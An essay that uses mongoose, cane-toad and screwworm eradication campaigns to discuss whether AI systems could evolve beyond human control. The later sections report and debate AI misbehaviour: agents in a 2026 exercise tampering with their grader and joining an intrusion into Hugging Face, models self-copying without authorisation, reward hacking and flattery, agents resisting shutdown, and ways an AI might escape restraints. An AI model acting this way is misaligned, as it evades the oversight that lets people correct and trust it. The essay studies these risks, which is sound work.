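People can sometimes reverse a release. The largest successful eradication of mongooses was on Amami Ōshima, a 712-square-kilometre Japanese island where people released about 30 of them in 1979 to kill venomous snakes. By 2000 there were about 10,000, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024), and native animals such as the Amami rabbit were disappearing wherever the mongooses spread.

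The zoologist Nobuo Ishii (2025) puts the mongooses' annual growth at 40 per cent. At that rate, trappers have to remove more than 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29 per cent, of the mongooses each year to shrink the population. Local governments began trapping in 1993, and the national government started an eradication project in 2000 that paid a bounty for each mongoose.

The bounty reduced the number of mongooses, but they continued to spread. Trappers worked mostly along roads, and mongooses have such small home ranges that many in the forest never came near a trap. A bounty also gives trappers less reason to continue as the population falls, because it pays the same for the last mongoose, which can take weeks to find, as for one of the first.

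From 2005 a paid team, the Amami Mongoose Busters, took over. They spread more than 30,000 traps across almost the whole island, including its steep forests. Many were tubes that killed the mongoose, so nobody had to check them every day. Some native animals died in the traps too. The people running the project accepted this because mongooses were killing more of them, but also redesigned the traps to reduce the deaths.

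Traps alone did not catch every mongoose, so the team brought in dogs in 2008 to track survivors by scent, and placed more than 300 automatic cameras. In 2016 they discovered a small group living on a roadside slope under nets that held back falling rocks. The nets kept out both traps and dogs, so the group was safe there without having inherited any fear of traps. The team put out poisoned bait in 2017 and 2018, and the cameras recorded no more mongooses there.

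The team caught the last known mongoose in April 2018 but continued to search for six years. Dogs and handlers walked 14,789 kilometres, according to a 2025 booklet from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. In September 2024 the ministry declared the mongoose eradicated, after two statistical models gave probabilities of eradication of 99.7 and 98.9 per cent. Such models depend on estimates of how likely the searchers were to find a mongoose that was there. Using traps, cameras and dogs together made it less likely that any animal would evade all three.

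The project cost 3.573 billion yen (about US$25 million at the 2024 exchange rate) between 2000 and 2024, according to the ministry's slides on the eradication (2024). That is nearly 120 million yen for each mongoose originally released. Removing about 32,600 mongooses took 820 person-years of paid staff time, in addition to the work of the bounty trappers. Kubo and Mameno concluded in *Mongoose eradication achieved on Japanese World Heritage island* that the social benefits outweighed the costs.

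Native frogs, rats and rabbits recovered as the mongooses declined, and introduced black rats did not increase much. But stray cats still hunt in the forest, and the ministry now considers them the most dangerous predator on the island. Mongooses could also return in cargo from Okinawa, where they still live.

### Why islands are easier than continents

Before Amami Ōshima, people had eradicated mongooses from nine islands. The largest island where a planned campaign had removed an established population was Fajou in the Caribbean, which covers about one square kilometre. Trappers caught 76 mongooses there. Upolu in Samoa is larger than Amami Ōshima, but trappers there removed a single mongoose before a population could form. *A review of the small Indian mongoose management and eradications on islands* (Barun, Hanson and colleagues, 2011) had concluded that larger islands needed more efficient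 methods. On Okinawa, the current goal is still to remove mongooses only from the north of the island, according to the ministry's 2024 plan to prevent their return to Amami.

Eradication can fail even on islands. MacKay, Russell and Murphy found that attempts to eradicate mice had failed on 17 of 45 islands. But few new animals reach an island. Where newcomers keep arriving, removing most of the residents each year may never eradicate the population. Suppose λ is 2, trappers remove 75 per cent of the animals each year, and 100 more then wander in. Breeding and trapping together halve the resident population each year, but the total settles at 200, because half of 200 plus 100 newcomers is 200. If the trappers stop, the population immediately starts growing.

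The Australian government spent more than 20 million Australian dollars on cane toads between 1986 and 2009 without stopping their spread in northern Australia, Tingley and colleagues report. Volunteers can collect a large share of the toads around a pond, but near the invasion front others soon replace them. Hand collection has worked better against isolated groups. It eradicated the toads on an island off Bermuda and seems to have helped remove small populations at Port Macquarie and in Sydney. New groups can still start far from the main range. In November 2026, officials were searching for a cane toad in Adelaide, far from any containment line, according to The Queenslander's *Authorities hop to it to find elusive cane toad* (2026).

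People can sometimes create a boundary on a continent. Toads in dry country need frequent access to water, and in the dry season they gather at dams that farmers built for cattle. A team can fence a dam in about three hours, and the toads that can't get in die. Tingley and colleagues describe a plan to block the toads' route into the Pilbara region of Western Australia with a strip where they can't reach any water. They also suggest releasing slow-moving toads from long-settled areas ahead of the front, so that interbreeding makes toads at the front less likely to cross the strip. The plan uses what biologists learned about the toads' evolution, but it requires people to release a pest in places it has not reached.

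In the United States, a campaign of about 20 years removed the nutria, a large South American rodent, from the Delmarva Peninsula in the east. Officials declared it gone in 2022. This shows that eradication is possible on a mainland, but the peninsula's shape helped by limiting the routes nutria could use to return.

### Limiting reproduction before release

Preventing a population from forming is cheaper than removing it later. One method is to release only sterile animals. Entomologists have done this since the 1950s to control the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. They rear millions of the flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch.

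If there are N wild males and S equally attractive sterile ones, a share N/(N + S) of females will mate with a fertile male. The population then shrinks if S is more than (λ − 1) times N, where λ is the factor by which it would grow each generation without releases. Suppose λ is 5 and people release 9,000 sterile males among 1,000 wild ones. Only a tenth of the females produce young, so the next generation has 500 wild males. If people repeat the same release each generation, the number falls to about 132, then 9, then none. Trappers catch fewer animals as a population shrinks, but sterile males become more effective because they increasingly outnumber the wild ones.

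This method cleared the screwworm from the United States, Mexico and Central America, and continued releases in Panama kept flies from returning from South America. The barrier failed in 2023, when cases in Panama rose sharply, and the fly reached Mexico again by late 2024. The method can also fail because rearing insects in factories changes them. After a large outbreak in 1972, Bush, Neck and Kitto argued that constant warmth during rearing had selected for variants that made the flies less active outdoors, though other researchers disputed this.

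Wild insects can evolve too. During a campaign against the melon fly on Okinawa, Hibino and Iwahashi (1991) found wild females that had become unwilling to mate with sterile males. Females that could tell sterile males from fertile ones left more young, so the releases favoured choosiness, much as traps favour trap-shyness. Japan still eradicated the fly there by 1993, because it released very large numbers of sterile males.

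The grass carp, an Asian fish, needs a different method because the released fish themselves eat the water weeds that people want to control. Hatcheries expose newly fertilised eggs to pressure or heat, which gives the fish three sets of chromosomes instead of two and makes them effectively sterile. The treatment sometimes fails, so American producers test each fish, and government inspectors then test 120 from each batch. The individual tests matter because a batch with 1 per cent fertile fish would pass the inspectors' check about 30 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁰).

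Sterile grass carp can still strip a lake of the plants that other animals need, and they may live for more than ten years. The larger failure was that people also stocked fertile carp, legally in some states and illegally in others, and grass carp now breed in rivers that flow into Lake Erie. A rule requiring sterile carp works only if nobody nearby releases fertile ones.

Geneticists have also built insects that can mate but whose young die. The company Oxitec gave *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, which spread dengue, a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood unless they get an antibiotic, which the factory supplies but mosquitoes in the wild rarely find. Releases of males greatly reduced local populations in trials in the Cayman Islands and Brazil. The gene should disappear after the releases stop, but mosquitoes from elsewhere can then move in. In the laboratory, a few per cent of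 the offspring survive without the antibiotic. Evans and colleagues (2019) found other genes from the released strain in wild mosquitoes at a Brazilian site. The journal later attached an expression of concern about how the paper presented its results. There was no evidence that these mosquitoes were more dangerous.

### Gene-edited cane toads

Shine's team is now trying to control cane toads with their own tadpoles. The tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species, but normally they soon turn into toads and leave the water. The team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that tadpoles need for this change. Cane Toads in Oz's *Peter Pans* reports that the edited tadpoles were still tadpoles months later and ate about four times as many eggs as ordinary tadpoles. They much preferred toad eggs to those of native frogs. Because they never become adults, they cannot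 breed and pass on the edit.

The researchers had first tested the tool by disabling a gene for skin colour, because white tadpoles make a successful edit easy to see. In *Efficient CRISPR-Cas9-mediated genome editing of the cane toad (Rhinella marina)*, a 2025 preprint, 87.6 per cent of the edited larvae were almost completely white, but only 2.3 per cent were completely so. Most were mosaics, meaning that some of their cells still had a working gene. If a released mosaic tadpole had enough working cells to grow up, it could add to the toad population that the release was meant to reduce. Breeding from edited animals could avoid this. Edited mothers passed on the change almost every time, but their young have no working copy of the gene only if they also inherit a disabled copy from their father.

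Colour might also have served as a label for released tadpoles, but *Genetically-altered toads explain why albino animals are rare in nature* (Molloy, 2025) reports that albino toads compete poorly with normal ones.

When the team described the non-maturing tadpoles, it had not released any and planned to test them first in large outdoor enclosures with native fish, turtles and insects. Early results were encouraging, since native frogs and fish rarely tried to eat the tadpoles and did not get sick from eating a few. The tadpoles also swim readily into baited traps, so people could remove them from a pond. The researchers think the best places to start are isolated farm ponds in dry country and ponds on small islands. People would have to restock each pond as its tadpoles died, which would be very difficult across the toads' whole range.

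Wild toads may also adapt. *The evolution of targeted cannibalism and cannibal-induced defenses in invasive populations of cane toads* (DeVore and colleagues, 2021) found that tadpoles in Australia are much more cannibalistic than those in the toad's native range. Australian hatchlings, in turn, have evolved to spend less time in the stage when tadpoles can eat them. Ponds full of hungrier tadpoles would favour hatchlings that develop even faster.

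## Whether training AI resembles breeding animals

Once cane toads were breeding without human control, the invasion selected for toads that travelled farther. Some writers on AI expect competition to reshape AI systems in a similar way, while others think AI companies are more like dog breeders. Companies choose which AI systems to copy, sell and retire, much as breeders choose among animals, but they also train each system by gradient descent, which changes the system itself instead of picking the best of many.

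### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which nonliving things can also meet: individuals differ, they pass on some of their differences, and the differences affect how many descendants they leave. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many different systems, new systems keep features of old ones, and some spread more widely than others.

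Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI, meaning systems that pursue their own ends with little regard for people. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies will copy it. Managers may check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. Companies that refuse to hand over decisions lose business to those that do. If AI systems eventually build their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and the systems their original programmers constrained least would change fastest.

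On this view, a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less careful developers would build agents that outcompete theirs. Animals evolve to help their relatives, or others that return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that were better than people at everything.

Livestock breeding gives the argument some support. Poultry breeders have kept selecting for fast growth because it earns them money, even though it leaves the parent birds hungry. Companies might likewise keep selecting for profitable misconduct if the harm fell on others. But this applies only where misconduct is profitable, and laws and customers can change whether it is.

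### Who controls reproduction

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, because dogs differ, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more pups than others. Yet many breeds have become gentler, because people kill aggressive dogs or don't breed from them. Lewontin's conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

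Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated at present, since people decide which systems to develop, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. An AI system that did copy itself without supervision would have gone feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such copying could produce selfish and dangerous systems.

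They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, and the systems would still be domesticated in this sense because the army would control which ones it copied.

Developers can also get behaviour they did not want. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to roughly 1,200 AI agents, each in its own isolated environment. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, report that about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, although some agents refused or held back. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour, but they were not feral, because people had built them and chosen to run them.

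The laying hens suggest that selection by people with foresight can produce selfishness, though Boudry and Friederich doubt that it will. Breeders controlled every mating, and none wanted hens that injure their cage-mates, but choosing the best individual layers could still favour bullies. A company could make the same mistake if it judged each AI agent by its own results and did not record the harm it did to the others. Muir avoided the mistake in hens by selecting whole families, which he could do only because he decided which birds would breed. Control of reproduction lets people correct such a mistake only if they notice it.

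Competition could make companies slow to correct their mistakes, but Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, partly because regulators, customers and courts punished failures. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition can reward safety when people can see who is unsafe, but an AI agent's flaws may be harder to see than a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand much less about how it works.

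Their paper deals only with natural selection and sets aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. An AI system could become dangerous in that way without any history of competition, so a complete answer to Hendrycks would not settle whether AI is safe.

### How Darwinian AI development is

Selection can be more or less blind. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions describe how closely each population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is how smoothly success changes as traits change, since selection can improve a trait step by step only if small changes make small differences. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

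Wild cane toads are close to the textbook case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich place AI development further away. A company can borrow ideas from any competitor, so AI systems have more tangled lines of descent than toads, which inherit their genes from two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while toads change through small variations. It is unclear where variation in AI would come from, since computers copy files almost perfectly, so people introduce most of the differences between systems on purpose.

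Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to human direction. People can guide which variants appear and which survive, and the choice of survivors matters more. A breeder who waits for random mutations can still produce a gentle dog by choosing which pups to keep.

Boudry and Friederich also argue, less convincingly, that natural selection is less effective when traits pass between lineages. They acknowledge that bacteria often exchange genes. Yet bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance very quickly, partly because one species can acquire a resistance gene from another. If companies copy one another's successful systems, a profitable but harmful trait could spread through the industry in the same way.

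People might also continue to choose which AI systems survive but lose control over how new ones vary. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide which programs receive computing power. A dog breeder in this position could reject any pup, but the dogs would design the litters.

If AI systems controlled both steps, their evolution would no longer be domesticated, but it might not be blind either. Boudry and Friederich expect advanced systems to plan their own development, since a very intelligent system would have little reason to leave it to chance. That would avoid the particular danger Hendrycks describes, but people would be no safer unless the goals guiding that planning were good for them.

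### Many breeders or an ecosystem

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. They fear that AI evolution will move from breeder scenarios, which people control, to open ecosystem scenarios that nobody controls.

Both artificial and natural selection already occur inside computers. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and vary them again. This is breeding, because a person defines "best". In a program called Tierra, by contrast, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either. Tierra runs in a closed environment, so its parasites cannot spread to other computers.

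The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version codes better. Müller and colleagues think that such systems are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right that this is still breeding, but the selection uses an automatic score, so any flaw in the score can affect many generations before a person looks at the results.

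Müller and colleagues also worry about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, copy and modify the model. Users, hobbyists and competitors then select variants for their own purposes, without coordination. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select variants that hold people's attention, and a criminal might select ones that get past safety filters.

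Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked without a central plan, as when thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Because these people wanted different things, their plants and animals became more varied, and Boudry thinks similar variety would make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish. He compares deliberately addictive AI systems to cigarettes, which do harm because companies profit from them.

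Boudry's reply shows that uncoordinated selection need not be blind, but it can still be dangerous. Separate breeders and buyers, with no central programme, made XL Bullies common in Britain before the government acted. The government could at least require owners to neuter their dogs, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no comparable way to stop others from copying them.

Open-weight models are still easier to control than toads in one respect, because a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas toads released into a pond breed by themselves. Publishing a model is therefore more like giving breeding stock to anyone who asks than like releasing a biological control agent. It would become more like a release if the model could obtain computers and run new copies of itself.

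Imperfect control over AI reproduction could then make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that such control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, much as trapping can favour trap-shy animals. Müller and colleagues therefore want central human control of AI reproduction to be absolute.

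Complete control would be safest, but the campaigns against animals suggest that imperfect control can also succeed. On Amami Ōshima, traps, dogs, cameras and poison together reached every mongoose, though no single method did. Removal must also outpace reproduction. If unauthorised copies of an AI system multiplied tenfold between clean-ups, defenders would have to delete more than 90 per cent of them each time.

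### How near uncontrolled evolution is

Boudry also published a short commentary in the same journal as *Evolvable AI*, arguing that the paper overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that nobody knows the timescale well enough to be confident. They argue that governments should act now and plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

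In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the harm done by refusing a useful technology. One of his examples is opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels. Regulators of biological control face the same trade-off, but they can estimate the odds from records of hundreds of releases, and no such records exist for AI systems that reproduce by themselves.

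Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI could go wrong even under human control. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks on average, testers who try it on 100,000 tasks have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such failure (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). If people then gave it 100 million tasks, they could expect about 1,000 catastrophic failures.

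Boudry accepts the risk but points out that domestication worked even though breeders always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, without understanding genetics. However, a breeder's mistakes usually affected only a few animals at a time, and those animals differed from one another. Identical copies of an AI system share the same flaws, and people can run a great many of them at once.

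Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation as evidence that the danger is near. They regard this copying as an opening for uncontrolled evolution, not yet a result of it. Boudry emphasises the difference between copying and evolving. He notes that the coronavirus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control.

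The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. Boudry thinks AI systems will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

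It is reasonable to describe predators and prey that evolved together as being in balance, but less so when the predator is newly introduced. The rosy wolfsnail wiped out dozens of tree snail species in the wild because they had no defence against it and it could live on other prey. This shows that the usual balance between predators and prey is weak evidence about a predator that its prey has never met. It does not show that feral AI would be catastrophic, since most introduced species do not cause extinctions like these. Computer viruses are a better precedent for feral AI, though they mostly do what they were programmed to do.

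In the same month, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to make the dispute more concrete. They would have regulators check whether an AI system can:

- create new copies of itself
- pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code
- produce variants
- face pressures that favour some variants over others
- act on outside systems, such as web browsers or cloud computers

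They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's lineage, as breeders keep pedigrees. These records would help regulators see when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. The list sets no thresholds for the properties, but some of the limits Rana and Singh propose are definite, such as a ban on AI systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves.

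### How gradient descent differs from selection

The comparison so far has been with selection among finished systems, but AI developers get most of a system's behaviour from training, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare with natural selection. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online supplement to their book, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels evolved an urge to hide nuts. They did not evolve a plan to leave descendants, because that would have required a brain that understood winter, food and mating. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar instead of a concern for nutrition, and now that sweets are cheap, that taste often harms their health.

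Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similar shortcuts, since it strengthens whatever improves the score soonest. Training has often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models seem to have acquired a drive to flatter, even when flattery reinforces a user's delusions. On this account, AI developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer.

Selective breeding is in some ways closer to AI training than natural selection is. AI developers, like breeders, choose both the behavior they reward and the situations in which they test it, whereas natural selection has no purpose and nobody chose the winters that squirrels had to survive. Dogs are also a fairer test than squirrels of whether selection can produce concern for people, because people selected dogs partly for how they treat people. The results are encouraging but mixed. Most dogs never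 seriously hurt anyone, but breeders produced fighting dogs when they wanted them, and even a devoted dog has only a rough idea of what is good for its owner.

Gradient descent does not work like either kind of selection, however. There is usually no population of networks from which the developer keeps the best. The procedure takes one network and changes each weight, w, by a small amount:

Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

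Here E is the measured error, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. The small number η sets the size of the step. If the rate is 2 and η is 0.001, the procedure lowers the weight by 0.002. It does the same for every other weight, then repeats with new examples.

Selection can produce a similar movement. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to many traits at once:

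Δz = Gβ

The list z contains the population's average for each trait, and β describes how steeply reproductive success rises with each one. G is a table of how much the traits vary genetically and how strongly they vary together. Both formulas move a system toward a better score, and *Genes did misalignment first*, a forum post, cites Oly Sourbut's work on the conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent would give the same result. But breeders can only use the genetic differences already present in their animals, while gradient descent can adjust any weight at any step. It can therefore remove an unwanted habit that would take a breeder generations to breed out, as long as the habit affects the measured error.

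Correlated responses occur in gradient descent too. If a training step reduces one error, A, it changes another error, B, by approximately

ΔB = −η · Σ(∂A/∂w · ∂B/∂w)

where Σ means adding up the products for all the weights. Suppose there are only two weights, and the rates are 2 and 1 for A, and −1 and 1 for B. The sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so each step that reduces A makes B worse. This sum plays much the same part as the genetic correlation between two traits. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests went on to behave badly in unrelated safety tests. As with livestock, developers can include the second trait in the score, but only if they know to measure it.

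The effects of training also last longer in AI systems than in animals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that an animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but almost all of it is lost when the animal dies, and selection then only slightly changes which genes are common. An AI developer can train one network and copy it with everything it has learned, as if a trainer could make exact copies of one thoroughly trained dog. The copies also keep anything the network was taught by mistake.

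The technologist Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that selection in machine learning acts on weights, designs and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Toads evolve to avoid danger because a toad that makes a fatal mistake leaves no more young, whereas a network that gives a wrong answer has its weights adjusted and continues. Training of this kind puts no direct pressure on the network to keep itself running. Drexler adds that an AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task, with no lasting individual that could have an interest in surviving.

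This is a good reason not to expect animal-like self-preservation from training alone. It applies less to the period after training, when companies retire some models and build on others. That selection does act on whole systems, though it has had far fewer rounds than training has steps. The argument from short-lived models also becomes weaker as developers build agents that work on one task for a long time. Such an agent might avoid being switched off because it could not otherwise finish the task, even if its ancestors never competed to survive.

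| | Blind selection | Breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits in a wild population | Inherited traits in a population that people keep | The weights, usually of a single network |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder, sometimes without meaning to | Developers, through the examples and the score |
| How fine each change is | Coarse: each animal breeds or does not | Coarse: the breeder keeps or rejects each animal | Very fine: each step adjusts every weight slightly |
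| Whether the trained system can represent the criterion | Almost never | Only in part: a dog can learn what pleases its owner, but not what the breeder was selecting for | Often: a language model can describe what its developers want |

The difference in the last row may be the most important. Squirrels could not have evolved a direct wish to spread their genes, because they have no concept of genes. A large language model already has concepts such as honesty and human welfare, so training could in principle connect its motives to them. This makes a good outcome more achievable than it was for animals, but a model can have a concept of what people want without being motivated to act on it.

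A model can also represent the wrong criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that training examples often don't distinguish what helps a person from what makes the person say that it helped. Clever Hans's training had a similar ambiguity, since counting correctly and watching the questioner would have earned the horse the same reward. A language model represents both criteria, so its developers need examples where the two lead to different answers, much as Pfungst needed questioners who did not know the answer.

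### When selection favours helping people

If AI systems began to evolve more freely, they might still depend on people for electricity, computers and repairs. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to work out when he would be right.

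The model contains lineages of AI systems, and the instances (running copies) in each lineage share weights and equipment. An instance can spend everything it earns on making more copies, or it can spend a fraction c on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. The share of instances that behave this way, f, is inherited within each lineage. The model does not require any instance to care about people, and aligned behaviour spreads only if it makes the lineage grow faster.

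In each generation there is a probability p that a failure hits the whole lineage at once, for example because of a flaw in the shared weights. People then restore some of the instances. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At 0.5 they make no distinction, and at 1 they make no mistakes. If the lineage cannot restore itself, and people offer no other reward, its long-run growth rate is

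p · log[h(1 − s + f(2s − 1))] + (1 − p) · log[m(1 − cf)]

Here h is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves after a failure, and m is the number that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. A larger f raises the first term, because people rescue more of the lineage, but lowers the second, because the service costs resources. Starting from a lineage with no aligned behaviour, a little of it increases growth only if

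p(2s − 1) > (1 − p)c(1 − s)

If failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and the service uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, aligned behaviour persists only if s, the accuracy with which people target their help, is above about 0.86. At 80 per cent accuracy, selection eliminates aligned behaviour, even though the lineage needs people after every failure. Dependence alone is not enough, because a lineage that contributes nothing can also receive help. Bed bugs, for example, cannot live without people, but that dependence has not made them useful.

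Even with perfect targeting, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is only p/c, or 20 per cent in this example. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed behaviour harms people. For people to break even at that share, each unit of aligned activity would have to do four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm.

Aligned behaviour becomes harder to sustain as lineages learn to repair themselves. If a lineage's own repairs are worth a tenth of what people provide, the required accuracy rises from about 0.86 to 0.93. Once those repairs are worth about a fifth, no accuracy is high enough. This can also happen without any new ability if the AI population grows and people must spread a fixed amount of help among more instances.

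Regular rewards work much better than rescue. Suppose people also give instances a bonus in normal generations, worth a fraction B of what an instance normally produces, with the same accuracy as before. Selection then favours fully aligned behaviour if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

A bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough when accuracy is 90 per cent and the cost is 10 per cent. But somebody has to pay for the bonus and for telling the instances apart. Lo and Zhao show that people who don't contribute can do better than those who do, because everyone shares the benefits of aligned AI. Governments can overcome this problem by taxing everyone, which is how Japan paid for its mongoose campaign.

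The values of p and c are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The model also assumes that AI instances finance their own copies and that people only help or hinder them. Such instances would live more like barn cats than like the foxes on Belyaev's farm, and companies today have far more control over AI than the model assumes. The model is more useful as a warning about what could happen if that control weakened. Lo and Zhao find that aligned behaviour established through control gradually disappears after the control ends, unless people continue to reward it.

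How quickly this happens may depend on how much a system has already learned. Brennan and colleagues model agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and that learn from how often people reward each. Suppose an agent simply counts these rewards, and in some situation it has received 80 for following the rule and 20 for completing the task. If its developers then reward only the task, it will choose the task more often than the rule after just over 60 more rewards. With ten times as much early experience, this would take just over 600. The agent would break the rule increasingly often before then, and one that forgot its older experience would change sooner.

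## Whether human control depended on animals being less intelligent

To use rewards, tests and traps, people have to judge what an animal is doing, and they have always been more intelligent than the animals they judged. People have lost control of particular species, but no working or released animal has threatened human control of the world as a whole. If people stayed in control because they were more intelligent, this history is a poor guide to AI systems that become more capable than their developers. If there was some other reason, the history's relevance depends on whether that reason also applies to AI.

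### Five possible explanations

Human control over animals has four plausible explanations besides their lower intelligence. Many animals depend on people, some breed too slowly to outpace removal, all have physical limits, and people often decide which animals breed. Four cases show that some of these explanations fit the results only loosely.

| | Depends on people | Breeds quickly | People control its breeding | Result |
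|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working elephants | No | No | Seldom | They stay in service but sometimes kill their handlers |
| Pet and working dogs | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Most are safe, but some kill people every year |
| Cane toads in Australia | No | Yes | No | Nobody can recall them |
| Mongooses on Amami Ōshima | No | Yes | No | People removed them all after 25 years of trapping |

Animals' dependence on people does not by itself give people control over them. Most of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, though many feed on human refuse. Elephants in Myanmar's timber camps, by contrast, find their own food in the forest at night and still work the next day. But dependence limits the harm an animal can do, because a population that lives on a town's refuse cannot outlast the town. AI systems now depend on people for electricity and computers, but a capable system might learn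 to obtain these for itself.

Elephant populations have been easy to reduce because elephants breed slowly. A population grows by at most about 7 per cent a year, so hunters will shrink it if they kill more than about 6.5 per cent (1 − 1/1.07) each year. AI systems do not have this limit, since a computer can copy a model as fast as any other large file. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

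Physical limits also helped people control animals. A strong chain holds an elephant, and the sea kept Amami's mongooses on their island. But many restraints work only because the animal cannot think of a way round them. A person chained like the elephant could look for the key, pick the lock or persuade a passer-by to fetch bolt cutters. Physical restraint and lower intelligence therefore overlap as explanations for human control.

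People can control an individual animal without controlling its reproduction. They have worked with elephants for thousands of years, mostly without managing their breeding. Control of reproduction, which AI companies still largely have over their systems, matters more after a mistake, as it did with the toads.

### What the difference in intelligence contributed

Cane toads are much less intelligent than people, but people still could not recall them because the toads bred faster than they could be collected. *Evolvable AI*, the paper that distinguished breeder from ecosystem scenarios, draws a similar lesson from biology, arguing that AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it surpasses human intelligence. *Robot Evolution* likewise argues that robots that reproduce could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal. Even robots with little individual intelligence could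 be dangerous in large numbers if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

Among animals, the more intelligent species have not been harder to control. Elephants are far more intelligent than toads and strong enough to kill a person easily, but people kept them in service even though they killed some of their handlers.

Every animal in this comparison is less intelligent than its keepers, so the comparison cannot show whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Even if the more intelligent animals were no harder to control than the less intelligent ones, an animal more intelligent than its keepers might still be harder to control.

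Intelligence also gives people control mostly through tools and cooperation. In a forum comment, Michellis imagines the smartest human alone in a room with a cat, trying to control its behaviour and motives using only intelligence, and suggests that cats are already impossible to align. Owners usually manage cats with doors, tinned food and neutering. But people needed intelligence to develop these methods, and cats have developed nothing comparable for controlling people.

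The difference in intelligence seems to have mattered most after something went wrong. On Amami Ōshima, people changed their methods each time they found that some mongooses were evading capture. The mongooses could learn to avoid a trap, but they could not predict the team's next method or persuade the government to cut the team's budget. An AI system that could predict people's plans and persuade them to change course would weaken the other safeguards too, because it might find new sources of power, copy itself or talk people into removing a restraint.

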